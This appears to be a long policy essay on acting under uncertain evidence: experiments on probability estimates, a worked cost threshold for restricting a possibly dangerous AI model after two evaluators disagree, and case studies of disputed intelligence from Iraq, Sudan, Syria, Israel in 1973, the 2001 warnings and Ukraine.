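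Numbers made people more cautious, if they had any effect. Among 199 officials who saw only the hostage case, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials saw three different cases, and the overall effect on their support was close to zero (a fall of 0.10, p = 0.49). But in the same version of the hostage case, their support fell by 0.92, much as the first group's had, so the effect may be due more to that case than to numbers in general. Among 1,458 online participants, support fell by 0.45 across all the cases. These results don't support the fear that percentages push officials into acting.

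In a second experiment, the 208 officials and 1,561 online participants had to estimate for themselves the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. The officials' error scores were 14% worse when they used percentages than when they chose from seven phrases, mainly because their percentages were more extreme. The difference was not significant among the more accurate half of the estimators.

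This kind of overconfidence is widespread. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements the officials considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. Reading for two minutes about earlier participants' overconfidence significantly improved their accuracy.

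Statements to which the officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, so their low estimates were too low as well. The results therefore don't show that officials exaggerate threats or that governments should discount their warnings. These estimates were also quick answers to survey questions. When other researchers checked 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made in their actual work, they found that the analysts had been too uncertain, not too certain. A government would need to score its own testing body's past estimates to know which way to correct them.

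### The action threshold

Suppose that a danger is real with probability p. If it is real and the government does nothing, the harm is L, so the expected loss from doing nothing is pL. Acting costs C whether or not the danger is real, and averts a share r of the harm. The expected loss from acting is therefore C + p(1 − r)L. Acting is the cheaper choice when C is less than prL, or in other words when

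p > C / (rL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of danger above which acting costs less, on average, than not acting. For example, restricting a model might cost $1 billion and, if the danger is real, avert 40% of a $50 billion harm. The restriction would then avert $20 billion of harm, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

A government in this position should act on a danger that it thinks is probably not real, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. This conflicts with how officials talk about evidence. Someone who asks whether a model has been "shown" to be dangerous is requiring a probability well above 50%, which makes sense only if a false alarm does more harm than a missed danger.

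### Combining two evaluators who disagree

Suppose two teams test the model and disagree. Before the tests, the government thinks there is a 10% chance (the prior) that the model is dangerous. The first team's test detects 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm on 20% of safe ones. The second team's test detects 70% and gives a false alarm on 10%. The first result is positive and the second is negative.

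If 100 of 1,000 such models are dangerous, the first test is positive for 80 of them and for 180 of the 900 safe models. The second test is then negative for 24 of those 80 and 162 of those 180. Of the 186 models that test positive and then negative, 24, or 13%, are dangerous.

Together, the two conflicting results slightly raise the probability of danger, which remains well above the 5% threshold. The positive result multiplies the odds by 4 (80% divided by 20%) and the negative one divides them by 3 (90% divided by 30%), so the odds rise by a third. Averaging the probabilities implied by each team's result alone, 31% and 4%, would wrongly give about 17%.

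A 13% chance falls in a gap in Kent's table, between "almost certainly not" and "probably not". A minister who heard either phrase would probably do nothing.

This calculation assumes that the two teams' errors are independent. In practice, the teams may use the same benchmark or both give the model too little time, and then their errors will overlap. The table compares independent errors with the greatest possible overlap, where the first test flags every model that the second flags, dangerous or not.

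| Results | Chance of danger if errors are independent | Chance of danger if errors overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 76% | 44% |
| First positive, second negative | 13% | 10% |
| Both negative | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Correlated errors make the most difference when the two teams agree. If the second team has mostly repeated the first team's mistakes, two positive results are much less alarming and two negative results are less reassuring. With the split result, complete overlap in the teams' errors only returns the government to its prior of 10%.

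The probability that the model is dangerous also depends on which errors the teams share. If they share only their misses, the split result implies a probability of about 6%, because teams with the same blind spots would seldom disagree about a dangerous model. If they share only their false alarms, the probability is 21%. Acting is worthwhile in every case in this example, but if the threshold for acting were 10%, the government would need to know why the teams disagreed.

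When test results conflict, the decision depends more on the prior than on the tests. The split result justifies acting for any prior above about 4%, so a threat assessment that lowered the prior from 10% to 2% would reverse the decision even if nobody disputed the test results.

The error rates are also hard to measure. Hospitals can measure a test's accuracy on patients whose condition they later confirm, but AI testers have few models that they know to be dangerous in the relevant way. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices, for which an estimate is possible, had only about a 22% chance of detecting a real doubling in their success rate. Someone who knew only that the trial found no significant difference should lower the odds of a doubling by about a fifth, which would reduce a 10% prior to about 8%.

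### Cheap and reversible steps

Each possible response has its own threshold, which depends on the cost of the step relative to the harm it averts. Suppose that warning hospitals and utilities would cost the government $50 million and avert 10% of the harm, or $5 billion. The threshold for a warning is then 1%, compared with 5% for the restriction. If both tests were negative but their errors overlapped, the 2.7% chance of danger would justify the warning but not the restriction. However, a cheap step that averts almost no harm does not have a low threshold, and governments are often tempted by such steps.

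Having a good mild option also raises the probability of danger needed to justify the severe one. If the government must choose between the warning and the restriction, the restriction is worth its additional cost of $950 million only when that probability is above about 6%.

Reversibility lowers the threshold for imposing a restriction because a government can end a mistaken one early. Suppose the $1 billion is the cost of a full year's restriction, and the government will learn after three months whether the danger is real. If it then lifts the restriction after a false alarm, the mistake costs only $250 million and the threshold drops from 5% to 1.3%. The lower threshold applies only if officials do lift the restriction and customers come back. A restriction with no end date, or one that officials would find embarrassing to withdraw, should have to meet the higher threshold.

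### When another test is worth the wait

More information is worth having if it could change the decision. With the split result, acting at once averts $2.58 billion of harm on average and costs $1 billion, a net gain of $1.58 billion. Suppose a third team offers a test that detects 90% of dangerous models and gives false alarms on 10% of safe ones. The government could wait and act only if the result is positive, which would happen about a fifth of the time. Its average net gain would rise to $2.12 billion, because it would usually avoid spending $1 billion when the model is safe. The test is therefore worth up to $540 million.

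A weaker test would be worth much less. An independent test as good as the second team's would be worth about $50 million, because a negative result would lower the chance of danger to 4.7%, barely under the threshold for acting. A test that detected only 60% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, would be worth nothing, because the chance would still be 6% after a negative result and the government would act anyway.

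The drawbacks of waiting include any harm that occurs in the meantime. In this example, even the best of the three tests isn't worth waiting for if more than about 23% of the harm that acting now could avert would occur during the delay. If that harm would be spread evenly over a year, the longest justifiable delay is a little under three months. Repeating a cyber test might take a few weeks, which is short enough, but a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues would take too long. A longer wait can be justified if the developer agrees to hold the model back during the test, since little harm can then occur. The acceptable wait is shorter if the developer is about to publish the weights.

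This is why Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report responsiveness along with likelihood. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more intelligence on the Abbottabad compound. By the following spring, the agencies had run out of useful ways to get it, and each week of delay gave bin Laden another chance to leave. Bush was in the opposite position over al-Kibar in 2007. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon and his agencies could keep watching it, so waiting cost him little. (Israel bombed it later that year.)

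Analysts can also check their estimates by considering how they expect new evidence to change them. If they expect the next test to raise an estimate on average, they should raise it now.

Disagreement among analysts can lead officials to favour delay even when further study is unlikely to help. In 2016 Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 officials at the US National War College scenarios that varied in how much the analysts disagreed and whether further study might change the assessment. When further study might change it, officials favoured delay about equally whether or not the analysts disagreed. When further study was unlikely to change it, support for delay was 5.01 out of 7 if the analysts disagreed substantially and 4.31 if they mostly agreed.

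Governments may delay because an action is easier to defend politically when experts agree. But waiting does not bring agreement if no new evidence is coming. A contested AI evaluation could easily lead to such a delay, particularly where the dispute is about values or definitions.

### Guesses, tail risks and false alarms

Nobody knows L or r, but a government can calculate how much harm acting must avert to justify its cost. At a 13% chance of danger, acting is worthwhile if it would avert harm of at least 7.75 times its cost. With r at 40%, acting would still be worthwhile if the harm were $20 billion instead of $50 billion. Ministers only have to judge whether the harm averted would be at least 7.75 times the cost. Doing nothing also relies on a guess that it would be less.

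The guess about r is more doubtful than the guess about L. If attackers could easily switch to another model of similar ability, a restriction might avert only 5% of the harm, and the probability of danger needed to justify it would rise to 40%. If the restriction mainly took the model away from people who were using it to fix security flaws, r could be negative, and no probability of danger would justify the restriction.

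Multiplying the average harm by the average share averted can also mislead. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, an amateur attack would do $10 billion of harm, and a restriction would avert 70% of it. In the other, a state attack would do $90 billion of harm, and the restriction would avert 10% of it. The averages are still $50 billion and 40%, which multiply to $20 billion. But the restriction would avert only $8 billion on average, so the true threshold is 12.5%, and a 13% chance of danger is barely above it. This pattern seems plausible for AI, since the most capable attackers are probably also the hardest to stop by limiting access.

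Another objection is that a large enough L can justify anything. If the harm were a million times the cost of acting, the threshold would be 2.5 in a million, and almost any rumour would meet it. Verbal descriptions of probability are especially unhelpful when the probabilities are this small. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that an analyst who calls a risk "remote" could mean one in ten or one in a million.

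One reply is to ask how much the evaluation changes the probability of harm. The positive result in the example multiplies the odds by four, so it could raise a chance of one in a million only to four in a million. Someone who would restrict the model at four in a million is relying almost entirely on the size of the harm, and would probably have wanted to restrict it, and every similar model, before the test. Restrictions can also carry extreme risks, for instance by leaving defenders with weaker tools than attackers, and a fair comparison has to include those risks.

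Tail risks still matter despite these replies. A small chance of an engineered pandemic is worth spending something to reduce. It justifies cheap steps such as contingency planning, which Kent wanted the word "possible" on its own to prompt. But it is a weak reason for expensive restrictions on one particular model unless evidence about that model has raised the estimate substantially.

The objection about false alarms is harder to answer. A government that acts whenever the chance of danger is 13% will be wrong about 87% of the time, even if its estimates are perfect. Companies and the public may stop listening after the first few false alarms, and later warnings would then avert less harm. If each false alarm also costs K in lost credibility, the threshold for acting becomes (C + K) / (rL + K). With K at $1 billion, it rises from 5% to 9.5%. With K at $2 billion, it rises to 13.6%, which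 is just enough to reverse the decision in the example.

Nobody has a good estimate of K, and misses also damage credibility, which pushes the threshold back down. A government can also reduce K by stating a probability with its warning, which makes people less likely to feel misled, and by requesting a temporary delay, which is less embarrassing than a ban if the alarm proves false. Some apparent false alarms will be successes, because nothing happens when a precaution works. A government that recorded a probability of "13%" for thirty dangers could later check whether about four had turned out to be real, at least where the truth came out, which it could not do if it had called each one a "serious possibility".

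## Cases where governments acted on disputed intelligence

Governments had to act on disputed evidence about weapons long before there were AI models to test. In 1998 the United States bombed a factory in Sudan that it suspected of making an ingredient of nerve gas. In 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. In 2007 it declined to bomb a reactor in Syria, and Israel then bombed the reactor. Official inquiries and declassified documents show what officials knew in each case, who disagreed and what became of the disagreement.

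The cases can also be used to test two explanations of how governments decide. Officials may assess the threat from the evidence and then choose a policy, or they may already prefer a policy and read the evidence in its favour. Scholars call it politicisation when such a preference distorts the work of intelligence analysts.

### Iraq and the aluminium tubes

In early 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, according to The New York Times. Until then, they had seen no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted the nuclear weapons programme it had before the 1991 Gulf War. The tubes could serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium used in bombs. They could also serve as bodies for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq had copied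 from the Italian Medusa.

The CIA decided that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets. The fullest account of the dispute is *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

| Feature of the tubes | CIA's argument for centrifuges | Energy Department's reply |
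|---|---|---|
| Diameter | Close to a known early centrifuge design | Too narrow; Iraq's own pre-1991 prototype was four to five times as effective |
| Wall thickness | Similar to old designs that Iraq had built without much foreign help | Too thick; one of those designs had never worked beyond a pilot plant |
| Manufacturing tolerances | Too tight, and so too costly, for a rocket | Looser than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges; inexperienced engineers who copy a rocket often ask for too much precision |
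| Price | Up to $17.50 each, a sign of high priority | A US manufacturer quoted $19.27 without the tight tolerances |

The Energy Department also pointed to the size of the order. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this kind to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. No country with a secret programme had ever run that many centrifuges.

The most important comparison should have been with the rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996, which had exactly the same dimensions and were made of the same alloy. The Department of Energy published the measurements in August 2001. But the CIA relied for advice on rockets on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings. The center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions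 of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian Medusa rocket, but the agency refused because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The CIA was confident partly because the Army centre agreed with it, but this agreement was weak evidence because neither had made the obvious comparison.

The commission traces the mistake to 1991, when the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than they had believed. They were determined not to be fooled again. Suspecting Iraq was reasonable, but analysts then treated evidence against their suspicion as support for it. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Iraq would have said the same whether or not it was true, so the statement should have barely changed the analysts' estimate.

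Further testing didn't settle the dispute. A CIA contractor spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute, which gave a rough indication that it might work as a rotor. Tests at higher speeds in January 2003 initially suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA blamed the equipment, and the contractor supplied a correction, which the Department of Energy rejected.

### How the estimate recorded the dissents

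A National Intelligence Estimate is meant to give the joint view of all US intelligence agencies, and normally takes several months to produce. Congress requested the one on Iraq on 9 September 2002 and wanted it within three weeks. The agencies agreed on the text in a single long session. In the preceding weeks, an expert committee on nuclear intelligence had tried several times to meet about the tubes, but it never did.

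Most agencies concluded, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and treated the tubes as "compelling evidence" of this. The declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) include Energy's dissent as one sentence in brackets. Energy agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, but thought the tubes were probably not part of it.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) dissented more fully, in two paragraphs at the end. INR accepted Energy's technical judgement and added that Iraq had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret. It found the evidence inadequate to show that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. In an annex, it called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

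The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The remaining evidence consisted of some purchases with civilian uses, the movements of scientists, activity at a few sites and the African uranium reports. The commission found this too thin to support the conclusion. An Energy analyst who attended the meetings denied any political pressure, but admitted that the department had not wanted to say before a war that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Two agencies therefore rejected the main evidence, but a reader counting dissents from the main conclusion would have found only one.

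The number of agencies on each side was a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The agencies that intercept communications and analyse satellite images sided with the CIA on the tubes, though neither was an authority on centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research group that follows nuclear programmes, argued that the process had let weak evidence outweigh strong evidence. A president who is told only that "most agencies" agree cannot tell whether this has happened.

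The CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, and the short summary prepared for President George W. Bush included INR's view. The CIA also stressed that everyone agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. This was true, but the dispute was about what Iraq intended to do with the tubes rather than what they were capable of.

The agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and the key judgements include no agency's dissent on this. Yet the claim about mobile weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one Iraqi source, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story. US agencies had circulated almost 100 reports from him, which made the evidence look plentiful. Serious doubts about him arose before the war, but nobody passed them to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was then trying to remove weak material from his speech to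 the United Nations. The biological weapons claim was as wrong as the disputed one, but officials had less chance of noticing because the key judgements showed no disagreement about it.

### What the public heard

On 8 September 2002, the day before Congress requested the estimate, National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice said on television that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. Vice President Dick Cheney said the same day that the government knew "with absolute certainty" that Iraq was buying equipment to enrich uranium. *Senate Intelligence Committee Report Confirms Bush Administration Spun the Truth* (2008), a partisan page from the Democratic Caucus's Senate Journal, reproduces both statements. The New York Times later reported that Rice's staff had learned of the government experts' doubts almost a year earlier.

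In October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. It omitted the words "We judge that" from the secret estimate's opening statement that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes. It said that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists were the government's centrifuge experts. In February 2003 Powell told the UN Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, but did not say that the doubters included his own department's intelligence bureau.

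The WMD Commission attributes the missing caveats to how officials drafted the public paper. The White House had asked for it in May 2002, before there was an estimate to summarise. Officials would normally have derived the public paper from the secret estimate, but they kept working on the two separately, and phrases such as "we assess" disappeared when they tried to make them match. But Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, compared a July 2002 draft of the public paper with the final version and found that every change added to or sharpened the charges against Iraq. He took this as a sign that the CIA had rewritten the paper to suit the administration.

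The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated twice. In its 2004 report, it found that the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). In its 2008 report, it compared officials' speeches with the intelligence they had at the time. It found that the intelligence supported many of the general statements about Iraqi weapons, but that officials had sometimes expressed more certainty than the analysts (Crail, *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*). The committee approved the 2008 report by 10 votes to 5, and several Republicans called the investigation politically motivated.

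Rockefeller (2008), the committee's Democratic chairman, went further in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, accusing the administration of leaving out the Energy Department and INR dissents and declassifying only what helped its case. Anyone who published the material that stayed classified risked prosecution. Senators received the estimate only three days before they expected to vote on the war.

Britain's government published its own dossier on Iraq in September 2002. Its Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which prepares assessments for ministers, had been cautious about the tubes. Lord Butler's inquiry found in 2004 that the dossier left out the substantial re-engineering the tubes would need to work in a centrifuge. The omission, in words quoted by The Independent, "had the effect of materially strengthening the impression" of a nuclear purpose. Salon (2004) noted that the dossier also left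 out the JIC's admission of an "unclear picture" of Iraq's nuclear programme.

A later British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, concluded that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, according to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*. The inquiry did not find that Prime Minister Tony Blair had lied.

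### The inspections and the invasion

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By the end of February 2003 they had carried out more than 760 inspections at about 500 sites. In March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme or that the tubes were for anything but rockets. He also said that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were forgeries. Crail reports that neither the intelligence agencies nor the administration revised the October estimate in response. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

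After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of investigators, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It thought rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, though some facts did not fit this explanation well. For example, Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets while trying to buy precise ones abroad. The investigators attributed this mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. They also found that Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have been more useful for centrifuges than the tubes.

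### The Al-Shifa factory, 1998

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later, US cruise missiles hit al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The case against the factory depended heavily on a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected nearby. A laboratory had found that the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The CIA also had reports linking Osama bin Laden to Sudan's military industries, and those industries to the factory.

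The journalist James Risen reported in 1999 that some CIA analysts had wanted more soil samples before the strike, and that INR had told senior officials the link between the factory and bin Laden was weak. Only a small group planned the attack, in secret and under time pressure.

According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, National Security Adviser Sandy Berger asked what the administration would say if it spared the al-Shifa factory in Sudan and someone then released nerve gas in the New York subway. His question is an argument for acting on weaker evidence. President Clinton evidently also weighed the harm of acting on a false alarm, since he removed a Sudanese tannery from the target list, seeing little point in killing uninvolved people there.

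Berger's argument still needs an estimate of the probability that the intelligence was right. For that, the agent had to have taken the sample where he said he did, the laboratory had to be right about the chemical, the chemical had to come from the factory, and the factory had to have a connection with bin Laden. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true was 41%. A second sample would have strengthened the evidence for the first three claims, and the CIA had held the first sample for months.

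The strike killed one person and destroyed a major producer of medicines. US officials first said, wrongly, that the factory made no commercial products, and they had not known who owned it. The owner, Salah Idris, hired a chemist who found no EMPTA at the site, though Idris had an obvious interest in that result and the tests came after the explosion. The US government froze his assets, then released them in 1999 instead of defending the freeze in court. It also opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation, which might have settled the question. Clinton, Berger and others told the 9/11 Commission that they still thought the judgement had been right. The commission noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support it.

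### The al-Kibar reactor, 2007

In spring 2007 Israel showed US officials photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The photographs showed a reactor under construction that closely resembled North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. US agencies checked them against their own information and soon had high confidence that the building was a reactor. The disagreement in this case was over what followed from that conclusion.

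The CIA had low confidence that there was a weapons programme because it had found neither a plant for extracting plutonium nor work on a warhead. Cheney thought the reactor was obviously meant for weapons, since it was secret, had North Korean help and was poorly suited to producing electricity. He argued for a US strike. In his memoir, he recalls that Bush asked a meeting of advisers whether anyone agreed with Cheney, and nobody raised a hand.

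Both the agencies' judgement and Cheney's objection therefore reached Bush directly. Bush writes in his memoir that he told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking another country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. He proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Olmert rejected this, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

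The agencies were right about the building, which the IAEA concluded in 2011 was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria denied this, and nobody has publicly shown that the country had the other parts of a weapons programme. Cheney's inference was reasonable, but the CIA was also reasonable in refusing to give it more confidence than the evidence supported.

### Did evidence or policy drive the decisions?

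In Iraq, the order of events is strong evidence against the estimate having driven the decision to invade. The administration had not asked for an estimate, and by the time Congress requested one, the White House had already commissioned a public paper and Cheney had told an audience of veterans in August that there was no doubt about Iraq's weapons. The inspections already under way were also a further test worth waiting for. Inspectors had missed much of Iraq's programme before 1991, so their reports could not prove that Iraq had no weapons, but those reports should at least have prompted a new estimate. The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, concluded that diplomatic options had not run out by March 2003 and that the war was not a last resort.

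It is harder to say whether policy also distorted the analysis. The WMD Commission found no evidence that it did, and the Senate committee's 2004 report reached a similar conclusion. Analysts told the commission that nobody had pressed them to change a judgement. The political scientist Robert Jervis largely agrees in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), pointing out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had such weapons. He adds that pressure on the CIA was strongest over Iraq's supposed alliance with al-Qaeda, and that its analysts mostly resisted it.

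The history of the tubes supports Jervis on one important point. The CIA adopted its view of them in 2001, well before the administration's 2002 campaign for war, so the campaign cannot have created that view.

Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, sees more politicisation. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011) he argues that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a controversial policy and need the agencies' authority to persuade doubters. This would explain why the language became firmer in 2002, when little new information was coming in. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer whom Prados quotes, adds that successful politicisation is nearly always subtle, and that few analysts would admit it had affected their own work. This weakens the commission's finding, which relied heavily on analysts' own accounts. The commission also had no authority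 to examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

Some of the commission's own evidence points towards indirect pressure. Analysts in the CIA's weapons centre said managers rewarded judgements that fitted the accepted view. Two who pressed for corrections after the invasion said they were told to leave the centre. But this pressure may have had little to do with the White House. In a 2004 survey, 17% of the centre's analysts said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23% across the CIA's analytical branch.

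The two explanations most plausibly apply to different stages. The analysts misjudged the tubes mainly because of their own assumptions, and would probably have done so under any president. Policy had more influence later, when officials chose which judgements to publish, left out the doubts and ignored the inspectors. Better analysis might not have prevented the war, but it would have made it harder to argue for the war in public.

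Al-Shifa doesn't fit either explanation neatly. The factory was already on a list of possible targets when the embassy bombings created a strong wish to retaliate. The United States had learned nothing new about the soil, but evidence that might have led only to further investigation in July was enough for an attack after the bombings in August. Some of this change was legitimate, because the bombings showed that al-Qaeda was willing and able to kill hundreds of people, which raised the expected harm from any nerve gas it might obtain, although they didn't make it more likely that the factory was producing any.

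Al-Kibar shows that governments can read the same evidence in much the same way and still act differently. Israel faced a hostile neighbour that might acquire a bomb, so wrongly dismissing the threat could have been catastrophic for it. The United States was further away and already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Israel therefore had a lower threshold for acting, which can explain the two decisions without any distortion of the intelligence. The low confidence about weapons mattered to Bush largely because, after the Iraq intelligence failure of 2003, he would have had to defend another attack with another intelligence claim.

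Past errors also influenced the analysts. The agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before 1991 and overestimated them in 2002, and by 2007 they were careful to separate what they had seen from what they inferred. The Iraq error also made Morell cautious in 2011 about concluding that bin Laden had been found. Some of this caution is learning, but an analyst who lowers every estimate because the last one was too high is not judging each case on its own evidence.

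## Cases where warnings were not acted on

A false alarm can make a government slower to believe the next warning. In April 1973 an Egyptian informant told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin in mid-May. Israel called up some of its reserves, and no attack came. On the night of 5 October the same man warned the Mossad again. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon, before Israel had mobilised most of its army.

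### Israel in October 1973

About 80% of Israel's army consisted of reservists, so its defence plan depended on at least two days' warning. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, the Directorate of Military Intelligence had written that five or six days of warning was much more likely. The directorate was the only body that assessed intelligence for the government.

Its assessments rested on what Israelis came to call "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, this was the belief that Egypt would not attack until it had the air power to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. The evidence for it was good. The informant, Ashraf Marwan, was the son-in-law of Egypt's former president, and he had reported what President Anwar Sadat thought he needed before going to war. But Marwan later reported that Sadat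 had changed his mind and now thought anti-aircraft missiles would give enough cover for a short advance across the Suez Canal. In August the Soviet Union also delivered missiles that could reach Tel Aviv, one of Sadat's original requirements. The directorate still held that Egypt would not attack, although its reasons for thinking so no longer applied.

On 25 September 1973 King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria's army was in position to attack and that Egypt would probably join in. He gave no date, and senior officers dismissed the warning as guesswork. By 3 October Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from 2. On 5 October Soviet aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet advisers. Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate attributed the Syrian build-up to fear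 of an Israeli attack and the Egyptian build-up to an exercise. The exercise also deceived Egypt's own soldiers, and 95% of the 4,000 prisoners Israel later surveyed said they had learned of the war on the morning it began.

In 1973, a few Israeli analysts read the signs of war correctly. The officer responsible for Jordan told his superior, Aryeh Shalev, that Hussein meant war was coming, and Shalev called him an alarmist. The head of the Syrian division bypassed his superiors and told the army's northern command that war was likely. Shalev reprimanded him, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*.

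The directorate's head, Eli Zeira, also decided not to switch on secret listening equipment that might have settled the question. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) reports that the defence minister and the chief of staff believed the equipment was on and had picked up nothing useful. They therefore treated a test that nobody had run as a negative result.

On 5 October 1973, Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate still rated the probability of war as "low", or even "lower than low". That night Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian source for the Mossad, put it at 99%, according to the telegram published in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*. He expected the attack at about six the next evening. It came at two that afternoon, starting a war that killed 2,656 Israelis.

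The Agranat Commission thought the chief of staff, David Elazar, should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week, and a large one by 5 October 1973 even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. To recommend either, Elazar only had to think war likely enough to justify the cost of calling up reservists.

### The briefing of 6 August 2001

In the spring and summer of 2001, US agencies received a surge of reports that al-Qaeda was planning something spectacular. Most suggested an attack abroad, and the government acted there. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes how the military put troops in six countries on the highest alert and moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain, while the CIA and its partners disrupted suspected cells in operations involving 20 countries. Within the United States, the FBI asked other agencies for "extreme vigilance"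 but suggested no specific steps. An immigration official asked for a summary of the threat to share with field offices but never received one.

President George W. Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered on 6 August 2001 with an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" in his daily briefing. It was the 36th briefing item that year on Osama bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first on a possible attack inside the country. Much of its evidence dated from 1997 to 1999. It also mentioned about 70 FBI investigations, recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York, and activity consistent with preparations for a hijacking. It gave no date, target, or estimate of how likely an attack was.

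Two of the analysts who worked on the article saw it as a chance to say that the threat was current and serious. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he took it as history and found the 70 investigations heartening. The National Security Council held no meeting about the article. Proctor's 2024 monograph on warning helps explain the gap, because it treats persuading the people who have the power to act as a separate function from watching for threats. The August article contained alarming facts but no request for the president to act.

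It is hard to say what he should have done. According to The Vindicator's *Declassified memo outlines warnings*, officials later judged that the people photographing the New York buildings were tourists, so pursuing one of the article's few recent leads would have produced nothing useful. Asking the FBI what the 70 investigations had found and alerting its field offices would have been more useful, and both would have taken little effort.

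### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In autumn 2021 the United States and Britain concluded that Russia was preparing a large-scale invasion of Ukraine. They shared their intelligence with allies, then made an unusual amount of it public. In early December US officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. On 22 January 2022 the British government named a former Ukrainian member of parliament whom it said Moscow was considering as a puppet leader. On 3 February the US government said Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors, as a pretext for war. Two weeks later Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council step by step how he expected the invasion to unfold.

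The two governments withheld most of the evidence to protect their sources, so outsiders largely had to trust them. When a reporter asked for proof of the plan for a fake video, the State Department's spokesman could only point to the government's own announcement. Many people remembered the claims about Iraq's weapons, as Blinken acknowledged in his speech.

France and Germany could see the same troops but doubted that President Vladimir Putin would use them for a full invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March that French intelligence had expected conquering Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing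 panic and hurting the economy. Press reports named 16 February as a likely invasion date, and Russian officials mocked the warnings when that day passed quietly, but Russia invaded on 24 February.

The French assumed, as Israel had in its conception, that an enemy leader would not start a war that was bound to go badly for him. They were right that the attacker would suffer heavy losses.

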